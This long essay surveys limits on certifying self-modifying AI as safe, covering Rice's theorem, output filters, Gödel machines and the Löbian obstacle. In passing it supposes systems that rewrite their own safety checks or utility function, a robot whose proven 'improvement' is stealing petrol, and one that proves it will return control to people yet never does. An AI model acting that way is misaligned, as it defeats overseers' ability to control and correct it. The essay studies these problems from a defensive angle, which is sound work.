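HaltHarm is a single fixed program, and the undecidable question is which of its inputs lead to harm. So an overseer can face undecidability even when dealing with one particular program. Deciding whether to release HaltHarm is still easy, because some inputs make it harmful and so the answer is no. But an overseer can't release it and then block all the harmful runs and no others.

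The assumption about simulation also matters less than it seems to. HaltHarm is dangerous because step 2 runs a harmful routine when the simulation ends, not because it can simulate any program. Alfonseca and colleagues treat step 1 as harmless because a simulated machine is isolated from the outside world. A system that could simulate every program but had no route from the simulation to HarmHumans() would be safe in their sense.

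### Whether safety survives the next change

Neither argument involves self-modification. Suppose an overseer has somehow established that the current version of a system is safe and wants to know whether the next version will be too. Rice's theorem can be extended to this case.

Let Φ be a total computable function that takes the number of a program and returns the number of its successor. The versions of the system are then x, Φ(x), Φ(Φ(x)) and so on. Let P be the set of safe programs, and assume that it is behavioural, as Rice's theorem requires. The programs whose status stays the same after one change form the set

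K = {x : x ∈ P if and only if Φ(x) ∈ P}.

No program decides membership in K, provided that three assumptions hold:

- Φ respects behaviour: if x and y compute the same function, so do Φ(x) and Φ(y);
- the silent program, which never outputs anything, counts as unsafe, and so does its successor;
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

The proof is a check that Rice's theorem applies to K. If x and y compute the same function, they have the same status, and because Φ respects behaviour, so do their successors. So either x and y are both in K or neither is, which makes K behavioural. The silent program is in K because it is unsafe before and after the change. The safe program that becomes unsafe is not in K. By Rice's theorem, no program decides membership in K.

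The proof needs only one program whose status stays the same. Calling the silent program unsafe seems odd, but the proof works equally well if that program is safe and remains safe.

The assumption that Φ respects behaviour matters more. A real agent edits its own text, so two agents that behave identically but are written differently may well produce successors that behave differently. Without this assumption, the conclusion can fail. Suppose Φ makes one particular safe program unsafe and leaves every other program unchanged. Then K contains everything except that one program, and membership in K is trivial to decide.

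The theorem leaves open the possibility that an overseer who knows the current version is safe has a general way to tell whether the next one will be. Suppose "safe" means "answers every input", and Φ restricts a program so that it answers at most input 0. All three assumptions hold, yet an overseer who knows a program is safe can tell that its successor is unsafe, because every successor is. In this example, the only difficulty is finding out whether the current version is safe.

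For other choices of Φ, though, the stronger claim is true. Suppose a program is safe if it never outputs 1, and its successor, on any input, runs the old version on input 0 and outputs 1 if the old version stops. For any program T and input I, we can write a program that runs T on I and then outputs 0. This program is safe, but its successor is safe if and only if T never stops on I. So no general method can tell which of these safe programs will have safe successors.

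The impossibility arguments could lead to the sweeping conclusion that nobody can permanently certify a general system as safe. If no algorithm can keep a safety certificate valid when a system changes, then a lasting certificate seems possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and such a system would be narrow.

### A method for all programs and a proof about one

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts that no procedure can judge every possible program, but points out that engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

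The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use to show how hard containment would be, illustrates the reply. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts with a blank tape, writes as many symbols as any machine with the same number of states can, and then stops. No program can recognise the busy beavers of every size. In 2021 there were still about 40 five-state machines that people believed would run forever but had not proved would do so. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the record holder, a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, is the five-state busy beaver. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that undecidability doesn't prevent anyone from solving the problem for a given size, but that the algorithm required must become more complex without limit as the machines grow.

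A particular program can lack a proof of safety. Suppose a program searches through all the proofs of Peano arithmetic and does harm if it ever finds a proof of 0 = 1. The program is safe if arithmetic is consistent, but by Gödel's second theorem Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the program is safe. A stronger theory, such as set theory, can. So a claim that a program has no safety proof is always relative to a particular theory. Rice's theorem establishes only that no method works for all programs, which doesn't depend on the choice of theory.

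CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligent system would run arbitrary programs, arguing that engineers could design it not to. This is the weaker part of the reply. Agents that write and run their own code are useful partly because nobody has to list the programs in advance. It seems more promising to let such an agent run any program and control which results reach the outside world.

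CSER concedes that complex programs can still have unintended consequences in practice, and regards this as a serious source of risk. Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are rightly confident that their phones won't launch missiles. They doubt that this confidence should extend to superintelligence, but acknowledge that computability theory can't settle the matter.

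Even Yampolskiy, in the earlier paper on self-improving software, concedes that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the problems Rice's theorem raises. But he also points out that a proof about source code covers only that code, so somebody has to redo it after every change, though the new proof may be easier if the change is small. Choosing the first program carefully therefore gives an overseer one verified version, but a self-modifying system needs a proof that also covers versions nobody has written yet.

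### A filter that every version keeps

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its purchasing. The agent can be any program, including one that learns, runs code it has just written, and replaces itself completely. But it can act on the world only by sending payment orders to a filter, a few lines of code on a separate machine that the agent cannot alter. The filter forwards an order to the bank if it is for £1,000 or less and pays a supplier on a fixed list. It discards all other orders.

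We can prove that the system never pays more than £1,000 at a time and never pays an unlisted supplier. Every payment goes through the filter, and the filter forwards only orders that meet both conditions. If g is the agent and F the filter, the proof establishes

for every program g, the combined system F(g) makes only permitted payments.

The proof makes no assumption about g, so it covers every future version of the agent as long as F stays in place. It holds even if g never stops, because an agent that runs forever without sending an order makes no payment.

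This is consistent with the theorem about K. There is still no general method for telling whether an arbitrary purchasing program respects the limit, or will keep respecting it after a change. But the overseer of this system only has to confirm that the filter is in place. That is a fact about how the system is built, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to such facts.

The example refutes the claim that only narrow systems can have a lasting certificate. The agent can compute anything that any program can compute, and its behaviour may never settle down, yet its certificate is permanent. A defender of the claim could reply that a truly general system would also be able to rewrite its filter. But this makes the claim true almost by definition, since "general" now includes the power to remove whatever makes the system safe. The claim may fail even then, because a system might be able to rewrite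 its filter but provably never do so.

The filter stops the agent from paying £1,200 for something the company badly needs, however sound its reasons. The property it guarantees is also much weaker than "never harms people". The agent could still empty the account with a thousand payments of £1,000 each. A filter that kept a running total could prevent this, but no short piece of code can recognise a bribe, or tell whether an ordinary order for chemicals is part of a dangerous plan. The overseer got a permanent guarantee by replacing harm with something easy to define. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that no program can decide harm in general, even on their generous assumption that somebody has already defined it.

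### Systems that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) turn this kind of construction into a general proposal. They accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, and conclude that developers should build alignment into the architecture from the start. Developers would first prove that each of a finite set of components is aligned and that each of a finite set of operations preserves alignment. Any system they assemble from these is then aligned too, and there are infinitely many such systems.

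Their main example has a judge function J(i, o), which returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. The system works as follows:

1. the model receives i and produces o;
2. the judge computes J(i, o);
3. if the result is "true", the system releases o;
4. otherwise it releases a default output that the judge is known to accept.

The construction works for any model that always stops. If the model ran forever, the judge would have nothing to examine and the system would never answer. The purchasing filter could ignore this case because not paying was acceptable, but a system that must also respond needs a guarantee that it will stop.

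A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes a single pass, but running it in a loop can remove this guarantee. A language model produces text piece by piece and might never produce the marker that ends it, and an agent may call the model again and again. Developers already limit the number of steps in a single answer. Melo and colleagues propose a similar limit for the whole agent, such as a global counter that eventually forces it into a final state.

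They also suggest a reward that falls over time, so that the agent comes to prefer stopping. This is less secure than a counter because it works only if the trained system pursues that reward, and Melo and colleagues say nobody can decide, for arbitrary models, whether a system pursues its intended objective.

The claim that guaranteed stopping makes alignment and other properties decidable is too strong. For any program T, we can write a second program that, on input n, runs T for n steps and outputs 1 if T has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This second program stops on every input, but it outputs 1 for some n if and only if T eventually stops. So no method can decide, for all programs of this kind, whether they ever output 1.

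Exhaustive checking also requires a limit on input length. Melo and colleagues assume one in their neural network example, where inputs of L bits give 2^L cases to check, or about 10³⁰¹ for inputs of only 1,000 bits. They acknowledge that a decidable problem may still be too slow to solve in practice, which is why they prefer the judge, which has to examine only the outputs the system actually produces.

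They also acknowledge that a system that always stops can be thoroughly misaligned, and that in practice writing J is the hardest part of the design. The proposal shows how to enforce a standard of acceptable behaviour once somebody has expressed it as a program, but it doesn't make the standard easier to express.

### Finite machines and the cost of checking them

Real computers have finite memory, but considering only finite systems does not avoid every impossibility theorem. First-order logic uses "and", "not", "for every" and "there is" to describe objects and the relations between them. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. No program can even list exactly the sentences that are.

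A finite structure can represent a particular computer and its surroundings, and an overseer can in principle check it by going through every case. But if the guarantee has to cover every possible configuration, however large, there is again no general method. The program that runs T for n steps shows why, because checking it for every n up to a million leaves open what happens at a million and one.

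Computation time is a separate obstacle, even when checking a single fixed machine. Chess has a finite number of positions, roughly 10⁴⁴, but that is too many for anyone to examine. For sufficiently expressive specifications, the checking problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size. Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no method can solve every case of the checking problem in polynomial time.

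Both points show that finiteness alone doesn't make verification practical, but neither affects the proof about the purchasing filter. Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, rules out a single method for all cases, but a particular sentence can still have a short proof that covers every finite structure. The complexity results describe the worst case, and the proof about the filter is equally short however large the agent is.

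Some properties of a self-modifying chess program are much easier to prove than others. If the program passes each move it chooses through a small, correct routine that checks the move against the rules, it is easy to prove that it never plays an illegal move, and the proof still holds after the program has rewritten its whole strategy. It is far harder to prove that the program never throws away a winning position, because this depends on where long sequences of moves lead. CSER and Melo and colleagues are right about properties like legality, which a small fixed part can enforce one output at a time. For properties like never throwing away a win, the pessimists are right that there is no practical general method, although someone may still find a proof for a particular design. Much of what people mean by "safe" seems closer to never throwing away a win than to playing only legal moves.

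Repeated testing can't supply the missing guarantee. Suppose an overseer tests version t of a system on inputs 0 to t, adding one new input after each change. Version t might answer all of these correctly and every larger input wrongly. An overseer who sees only the test results can't distinguish this sequence of versions from one in which every version is correct. But there is no reason to expect such a sequence to arise by accident, and an overseer who could read the code would notice the cut-off at once.

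## Accepting only changes that come with a proof

No general method can judge every update, but some can be judged by proof. An overseer could therefore allow a system to make any change, as long as the system first proves that the change is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003) designed such a system in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. In a later lecture, Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber presents the design as a formal version of Good's remarks about machines that build better machines.

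### The parts of the machine

The machine's initial software, p, runs a problem solver and a proof searcher side by side. The problem solver interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The hardware runs in discrete steps, receives inputs (some of which count as rewards) and produces outputs.

A utility function u defines the machine's goal. It is usually the expected total reward from the present step t to the end of the machine's life at step T:

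u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)].

The proof searcher reasons from axioms, which are also stored in p. There are six kinds:

- hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- reward axioms give the cost of each instruction and output, and the value of each input;
- environment axioms describe how the outside world may respond to the machine's outputs;
- mathematical axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of symbols;
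- initial state axioms describe what was in memory at step 1, including p itself;
- utility axioms define u.

By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is nothing circular about p containing its own description.

The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, which build proofs from a few fixed instructions. One instruction adds an axiom to the proof, and another applies a rule of inference to earlier lines. A third adds an observation, such as the contents of part of memory at a certain time. A proof technique also writes a candidate rewrite called switchprog, a program that may overwrite some or all of p.

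The searcher is looking for a proof of a target theorem about the current switchprog:

u(start switchprog at time t₁) > u(keep running p at time t₁).

When a proof technique thinks it has one, it calls a checking routine:

1. the routine tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of a target theorem;
2. it tests whether there is still enough time before t₁;
3. if both tests succeed, it changes a bit called switchbit from 0 to 1 and waits for t₁ to pass;
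4. it hands control to switchprog.

The theorem includes a time because checking and switching take time, and a rewrite worth making at noon may be worthless five minutes later. Once switchprog has control, it can change everything except a few items the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

### Why the machine doesn't settle for a mediocre rewrite

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows that if u can be written formally and the axioms are consistent, then starting any rewrite the machine accepts has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The machine therefore won't accept a rewrite that merely beats its current program if waiting for a better one would have higher utility.

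The proof depends on the target theorem comparing the utility of installing a rewrite now with the utility of continuing to run p. The machine keeps searching while it runs p, so the utility of continuing includes everything it would find later. Suppose installing rewrite A now is worth 100, but the searcher would find rewrite B next week, and waiting for B is worth 120 even with the delay. Then the target theorem for A is false, and the machine should not be able to prove it. If B would take so long to find that continuing is worth only 90, the machine can install A.

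The last step of this argument requires the axioms to be sound, not just consistent, at least as far as target theorems are concerned. Suppose the environment axioms state that electricity will always be cheap. They may be consistent, and the machine may correctly deduce from them that it should turn itself into a program that uses a lot of power. If the price rises, it will have made a mistake.

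The rewrite is also "globally optimal" only relative to what this particular searcher would go on to find, so there may be a far better program that the searcher would never reach.

The theorem doesn't require later versions of the machine to prove anything. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine may delete its proof searcher in an environment that gives the most reward for repeating one simple action as fast as possible. The machine may also replace its utility function if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Schmidhuber argues that the first proof already accounts for any destructive later changes, since it compares whole futures.

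An overseer who expected a proof with every change might therefore get only one proof. The agent could not change the purchasing filter in the previous section, but here switchprog can overwrite the checking routine. Zhang and colleagues observe that the axioms are also stored in rewritable memory, so only the proof requirement protects them.

### Checking a proof and finding one

A proof is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A program can check a proof by going through the lines and testing whether each one meets this condition. This requires no understanding of the proof, and the program always finishes.

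Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, and almost none are proofs of anything useful. There may also be no proof to find, and because arithmetic is undecidable, no program can always tell whether a search will eventually succeed.

This difference means the overseer doesn't have to trust the searcher, because a wrong proof fails the check whether the searcher is brilliant, careless or malicious. The overseer also doesn't need to understand how the searcher found the rewrite, or to predict what the successor will do. The overseer has to trust only the axioms and the checker, and the checker can be small. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) presents evidence that a theorem prover with a small kernel is sound down to the machine code that runs it. This leaves much less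 to take on trust, though it doesn't end Yampolskiy's regress of verifiers.

Two features of Schmidhuber's design make it harder for an outsider to repeat the check. One instruction deletes lines from the stored proof to save memory. This is harmless inside the machine, because the instructions can only add correct lines to the proof, but an outside checker may need the deleted lines. The proof may also rely on observations that don't follow from the axioms. An overseer therefore needs a complete record of the deleted lines and a trustworthy log of the observations to check the proof independently.

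### Improvements that the machine must ignore

Schmidhuber acknowledges that even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove". Moser and colleagues show that any fixed, sound proof checker misses infinitely many improvements. Their earlier theorem was about checks that must always give an answer, but this argument lets the search for each proof run forever.

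We use the same one-task score J as before, where J(p) is 1 if program p outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A pair of programs (p, q) is a true improvement if J(p) = 0 and J(q) = 1. A program lists a set if it eventually prints every member and never prints anything else.

1. A program can list the provable improvements. It generates every possible string in order of length, checks whether each one is a valid proof that some q improves on some p, and prints the pair if it is.
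2. A program can also list the programs that score 1, by running more and more programs for more and more steps and printing each one that outputs 1.
3. Suppose that a program could list all the true improvements. Let q₁ be a program that simply outputs 1. The pairs (p, q₁) on this list would give us a list of all the programs p that score 0.
4. Every program would then appear on exactly one of the lists in steps 2 and 3, and we could find its score by waiting to see which. Rice's theorem rules this out, so no program can list the true improvements.
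5. The provable improvements are all true, because the checker is sound, but they can't be all the true improvements, because only the provable ones can be listed. If only finitely many were missing, we could add them to the list in step 1 and get a complete list, which step 4 rules out. So the checker misses infinitely many.

In this example, the improvements that the machine misses all start from a program p that runs forever, though the axioms can't prove that it does. If p visibly gives the wrong answer, the machine can eventually prove every improvement on it by running q until it outputs 1.

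The problem is worse for safety properties, which often require that something never happens. Suppose outputting 1 means making a forbidden payment, and a program now scores 1 if it never does this on input 0. If the current program makes the payment, a rewrite is an improvement exactly when it never does. A program can list exactly the rewrites that make the payment by running them all. No program can list exactly the ones that don't, because the two lists together would decide whether any given rewrite makes the payment, which is undecidable. The machine therefore misses infinitely many improvements to this one program.

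Stronger axioms would let the machine prove more, but the same argument applies to them. Letting the machine upgrade its own axioms doesn't help either, because the machine and all its upgrades are still one program, and another program can list whatever it accepts. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) object in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* that a Gödel machine can never go beyond what follows from its starting axioms. That is slightly too strong, since observations can give the machine new facts, but the starting axioms do determine what it can conclude from those facts.

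Schmidhuber responds that Rice's theorem is about infinite classes of functions, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. He also argues that many useful rewrites should be easy to justify. If a change takes a moment and doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, the machine may be able to prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating the utility of making it or of not making it. This is a fair reply to the claim that only trivial improvements are provable. But a machine with a limited life also has limited time to search, and Schmidhuber agrees that it can't benefit from a rewrite if it doesn't find the proof in time.

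The other defence, that people can't do much with an unprovable improvement either, seems wrong to me. Engineers constantly adopt changes that they have tested but not proved to be improvements, and many turn out well. They can use improvements that a Gödel machine must ignore, though they sometimes accept a bad change.

### What the overseer learns from the proof

Before the machine starts, an overseer can read its axioms and utility function. This may be the most valuable chance to intervene, because everything the machine later counts as an improvement depends on them. After a rewrite, the overseer has a proof that it was worth making.

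Schmidhuber notes that a short proof technique can produce a long proof, so if the proof is too long to read, the overseer may do better to read the technique. But even someone who follows every step of the proof learns only why one number is larger than another, not how the new version makes its decisions.

A correct proof also gives the overseer no information about properties that u leaves out. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that needs at least a litre of petrol an hour and earns reward in proportion to how long it survives. Suppose it finds a rewrite that makes it better at draining the tanks of parked cars. If the axioms include no penalty for theft, the rewrite counts as an improvement, and the robot can correctly prove that it is one. The overseer would have to look at the new code, or at what the robot does, to discover the problem.

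Even when u leaves nothing out, its designers have to decide how much each thing counts. Yampolskiy argues that no change to a general system is strictly an improvement, because it always gains something in one area and loses something in another. A Gödel machine can compare a version that is better at chess with one that is better at poker only because its designers have already decided how much each game matters.

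### Why nobody has built a full version

Schmidhuber's later overview, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, acknowledges that practical Gödel machines did not yet exist. This still appears true in 2026. According to Zhang and colleagues, practical self-improving systems have replaced the proof requirement with statistical approximations. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that one such system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, evaluates its rewrites on benchmarks.

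One obstacle is how long the search takes. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to their length. If the language has ten instructions, a technique of twenty instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time, so finding a proof this way could take around 10²⁰ times as long as running the right technique directly. The searcher is still "optimal" in the sense that this factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the proof. The machine could later rewrite its searcher to be faster, but the original searcher has to find the first proof. Schmidhuber suggests starting with existing theorem provers instead, and better provers shorten the search.

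A machine that accepts only changes proven to be improvements needs true axioms about its environment. If the axioms allow for almost anything, hardly any rewrite is provably better, but if they allow for too little, they may exclude what happens. Schmidhuber points out that the axioms can include probability theory, which lets the machine reason about uncertainty but doesn't determine which probabilities are right. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, argue that proofs of improvement are hard to obtain for learning systems evaluated on noisy data, and they accept statistical evidence instead.

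The most direct attempt to build a Gödel machine came from Schmidhuber's own group. Bas Steunebrink described it to Muehlhauser (2013) in the interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. Steunebrink had written a programming system, Sleight, in which a running program can inspect and change its own code and internal state. Sleight divides the machine's work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two, which gives an ordinary desktop computer about 50 million chances a second to examine itself. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved.

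For the proofs, Steunebrink was still working on giving the system a formal description of how its own code runs. Automated reasoning usually assumes that its subject doesn't change, but here the prover would have to reason about a running program that contained the prover itself, with limited time and memory. Steunebrink also mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle, because before changing its proof searcher even slightly, a machine may have to show that the new searcher's proofs are reliable.

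## Why a system cannot prove that its own proofs can be trusted

The obstacle that Steunebrink mentioned also applies to self-modifying agents other than Gödel machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in general form in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. "Tiling" means that a property persists from each version of an agent to the next because changing it would not serve any version's goals. An agent generally cannot prove that a successor is acceptable, even if the successor has the same goal, the same axioms and the same rule for acting.

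### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal theory F and takes an action b only if F proves that b achieves the agent's goal. We write Safe(b) for "taking b achieves the goal" and □A for "F proves A". This agent is crude. Demski and Garrabrant note that results about trusting a future self cover only limited decision procedures such as satisficers, which accept any action that meets a threshold.

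The agent is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. Building it is also an action, so the agent needs a proof that the successor will achieve the goal. It can't go through the actions of a smarter successor one by one, so it needs a general statement:

(1) for every action b, if the successor takes b, then Safe(b).

From the successor's code, the agent can prove something slightly different:

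(2) for every action b, if the successor takes b, then □Safe(b).

To get from (2) to (1), it needs to know that F's proofs of safety are correct:

(3) for every action b, □Safe(b) → Safe(b).

A person would readily add (3), since designers who didn't trust F would have chosen another theory. But by Löb's theorem, F proves □A → A only when it proves A. F can therefore prove (3) only if it can prove that every action is safe, in which case the successor wouldn't need a rule about proofs.

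If F can also prove that even one action is unsafe, then F would be inconsistent, so no consistent theory of that kind proves (3).

### A direct proof of Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem, but it also has a short proof of its own. Suppose that F ⊢ □A → A. Gödel's method of self-reference gives us a sentence L that F proves equivalent to "if F proves L, then A". The rest uses only the three derivability conditions:

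1. F ⊢ L → (□L → A), by the choice of L.
2. F ⊢ □(L → (□L → A)), because F can prove that it proves line 1.
3. F ⊢ □L → □(□L → A), by applying the third condition to line 2.
4. F ⊢ □L → (□□L → □A), by applying the third condition again.
5. F ⊢ □L → □□L, which is the second condition.
6. F ⊢ □L → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. F ⊢ □L → A, from line 6 and the assumption that F ⊢ □A → A.
8. F ⊢ L, because line 7 is what L is equivalent to.
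9. F ⊢ □L, because F can prove that it proves L.
10. F ⊢ A, from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines hold for any sentence A, true or false. The assumption is first used at line 7, and three more lines complete F's proof of A. A theory that assumed □A → A for every A could therefore prove every sentence.

A real agent can only search for proofs up to some length, but the obstacle remains. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) derives it from a weaker assumption about how efficiently a theory can check its own proofs. Let A(k) be a statement about a search that stops at length k. Suppose F proves that, for every large k, if A(k) has a proof within the limit, then A(k) is true. Then F has such a proof of A(k) for every large k. The result can also be useful. The paper considers a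 program that cooperates with another if it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. Two copies of this program find these proofs and cooperate.

### Checking one proof and trusting all of them

An agent can still use a proof that it has in front of it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs in the machine's own theory. If the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine can accept □A, that A is provable, but can't conclude A from it. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can already establish that the check will succeed. The machine may also have a short proof that A is provable when the proof of A itself would be too long to write out.

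Letting □A license any action that A licenses wouldn't fully solve the problem. Weaver points out that the machine might then prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either part, so it still couldn't act.

A condition about all numbers is harder to handle. Let A(n) be "n is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1". F can prove that, for every n, it has a proof of A(n). The argument has two cases. If n is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1, F can confirm this by calculation. If it is, F is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). But if F is consistent, it can't prove "for every n, A(n)", because that statement is Con(F).

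### The chocolate problem

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a toy problem in which an agent fails to approve its own copy. Somebody asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. We want a program that accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors that will do the same, however many times one program replaces another.

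A program that refuses every successor meets this requirement, but it can never improve. A program that accepts only exact copies of itself also meets it, but it would reject a copy with one comment changed. A more promising program, B, always accepts the chocolate, and accepts Y if and only if PA proves that Y is good. (We assume that B has some way to find out what PA proves.)

To avoid a circular definition, *working through a small tiling result* calls a program X good if every chain of successors starting with X, however long, consists of programs that accept the chocolate. B can accept its own copy only if PA proves good(B). With □ now meaning "PA proves", PA can reason as follows:

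1. B accepts the chocolate, so good(B) holds if and only if every Y that B accepts is good.
2. B accepts Y if and only if □good(Y).
3. So good(B) implies that, for every Y, □good(Y) → good(Y).
4. Let N be a program that always refuses the chocolate. PA proves that N is not good, so good(N) is equivalent to 0 = 1.
5. So good(B) implies □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1.

The attempt to prove good(B) fails at line 3, where PA would have to prove that whatever it proves good is good. Line 5 shows that it can't, since □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(PA). If PA proved good(B), it would also prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent, so B rejects B.

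B is nevertheless good if PA is sound, because PA then proves a program good only if it is good. So B is a sound check that rejects a good update. Moser and colleagues defeat a check with a strange program built for the purpose, but the update B rejects is just a copy of the current program.

Loosening B's rule can be worse than leaving it alone. Let C always accept the chocolate, and accept Y if PA proves "if C is good, then Y is good". C accepts its own copy, but it also accepts every other program. Call the quoted sentence S. If PA proves S, then C accepts Y, and if C accepts Y, then C is good only if Y is good, which is S. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem it proves S. C therefore accepts N, which refuses the chocolate.

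### Why ever weaker theories run out

An agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory than its own. Let F₀ be PA, and let F₁ be PA plus the following axiom for every formula A(x):

for every n, if PA proves A(n), then A(n).

Logicians call these axioms uniform reflection for PA. We get F₂ by adding uniform reflection for F₁, and so on. Each theory proves that whatever the one below it proves is true, so an agent that reasons in F₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in F₉, which can approve one that reasons in F₈. After ten changes the current version reasons in PA, and it can't approve a successor that also reasons in PA.

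Starting with a stronger theory only delays the point at which an agent runs out of theories. The agent could start with all the axioms of F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on together, which would let it vouch for any theory on the list. But it has to choose one theory for its successor, and if it chooses F₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, a million steps remain. Logicians extend this infinite list by labelling further theories with ordinals, numbers that continue past the finite ones. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so the agent still runs out wherever it starts.

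The successors also lose mathematical ability. PA proves each individual case of Goodstein's theorem, and it can prove that every case is provable in PA, but it can't prove the theorem itself. F₁ can, because uniform reflection lets it infer "every case is true" from "PA proves every case". So the successor that reasons in PA can't prove a theorem that its predecessor could, even if it runs on much faster hardware.

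### What an overseer can prove from outside

The overseer is in a better position than the agent. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski suggests that the question of when people can justifiably trust an AI system's decisions may be even more important than the question of trust between AI systems.

An overseer who accepts F₁ can prove statement (3) for an agent that reasons in PA, and can therefore approve the successor. In the chocolate problem, F₁ proves that B is good. If B accepts Y, then PA proves that Y is good, and by uniform reflection Y is good. This one proof covers chains of every length. The overseer can also keep using F₁ for each later version that reasons in PA, because the overseer isn't replaced. The theories run out only if each version has to approve the next.

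*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the Löbian obstacle forbids full certification of a successor. This conclusion is too strong if it also covers certification by an overseer with a stronger theory.

The overseer does have to assume F₁, which can't prove its own soundness either. According to *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026), general self-verification requires a substantially stronger theory. F₁ proves more than PA, but accepting it adds little risk, because if everything PA proves is true, then so are the new axioms and everything that follows from them. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, argue that anyone who accepts a theory of arithmetic is already implicitly committed to uniform reflection for it. Their argument assumes that equivalent theories carry the same commitments,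 and that these include any general statement whose every instance is plainly an axiom.

None of this would reassure someone who doubts PA, since the proof assumes what they doubt. Few people do doubt PA, but an agent that acts in the world, like a Gödel machine, also relies on axioms about its surroundings. If one of those is false, an overseer who assumes the agent's proofs are correct will share its mistakes.

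### When the system adopts axioms that its overseers reject

An agent that changes itself only on the basis of proofs in PA can't justify a move to F₁, because PA can't prove that F₁ is sound. But a system that accepts changes that do well on tests might adopt stronger axioms because they let it prove more.

If a successor uses a new axiom that its overseer doesn't accept, the overseer can still check that the successor's conclusions follow from its axioms. But when the successor proves that b is safe, the overseer learns only that b is safe if the new axiom is true.

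For some properties this may be enough. Suppose safety means a program never makes a forbidden payment, and anyone can detect such a payment by running the program for long enough. Then the overseer only has to believe the successor's theory is consistent. If the theory proved that the program never makes such a payment, but the program made one at step 5,000, the theory could also prove by calculation that the payment happened, so it would be inconsistent. In the theories that Łełyk and Nicolai study, consistency is equivalent to reflection for statements of roughly this kind.

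A consistent theory can prove that something will eventually happen even though it never will. If PA is consistent, Gödel's second theorem implies that PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent too. This theory proves that a search through all the proofs of PA will eventually find a proof of 0 = 1, but the search will go on forever. A system that reasoned with this theory and had agreed to return control to people once the search ended could prove that it would return control, and never do so.

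An overseer can avoid this by accepting only proofs in a theory they trust, but they will then reject improvements that need the new axiom. They could instead study the axiom and decide whether to believe it. Either way, they need a reliable record of which axioms each version uses, because a change of axioms may not show in the system's behaviour until much later.

### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

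In the 2013 interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein gave the main argument for working on the problem. Fallenstein didn't expect a real AI system to prove that its actions lead to good outcomes, and called the proof-based agent a toy model. But a system that rewrites itself billions of times must keep the risk of error at each step tiny. A risk below one in 100 billion per change would be enough for a 99% chance that a billion changes all go well.

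Fallenstein argued that experiments can't establish such a low risk, because nobody can test in advance how an early change will turn out after the system has become far more capable. The only known way to be confident enough about an untested situation is a computer-checked proof. Even such a proof covers only an ideal computer, so engineers would have to deal with hardware faults separately.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) defends idealised models more generally by comparing them with early work on computer chess. Searching the full tree of possible games is impractical, but practical shortcuts were hard to justify before people understood what they were shortcuts for.

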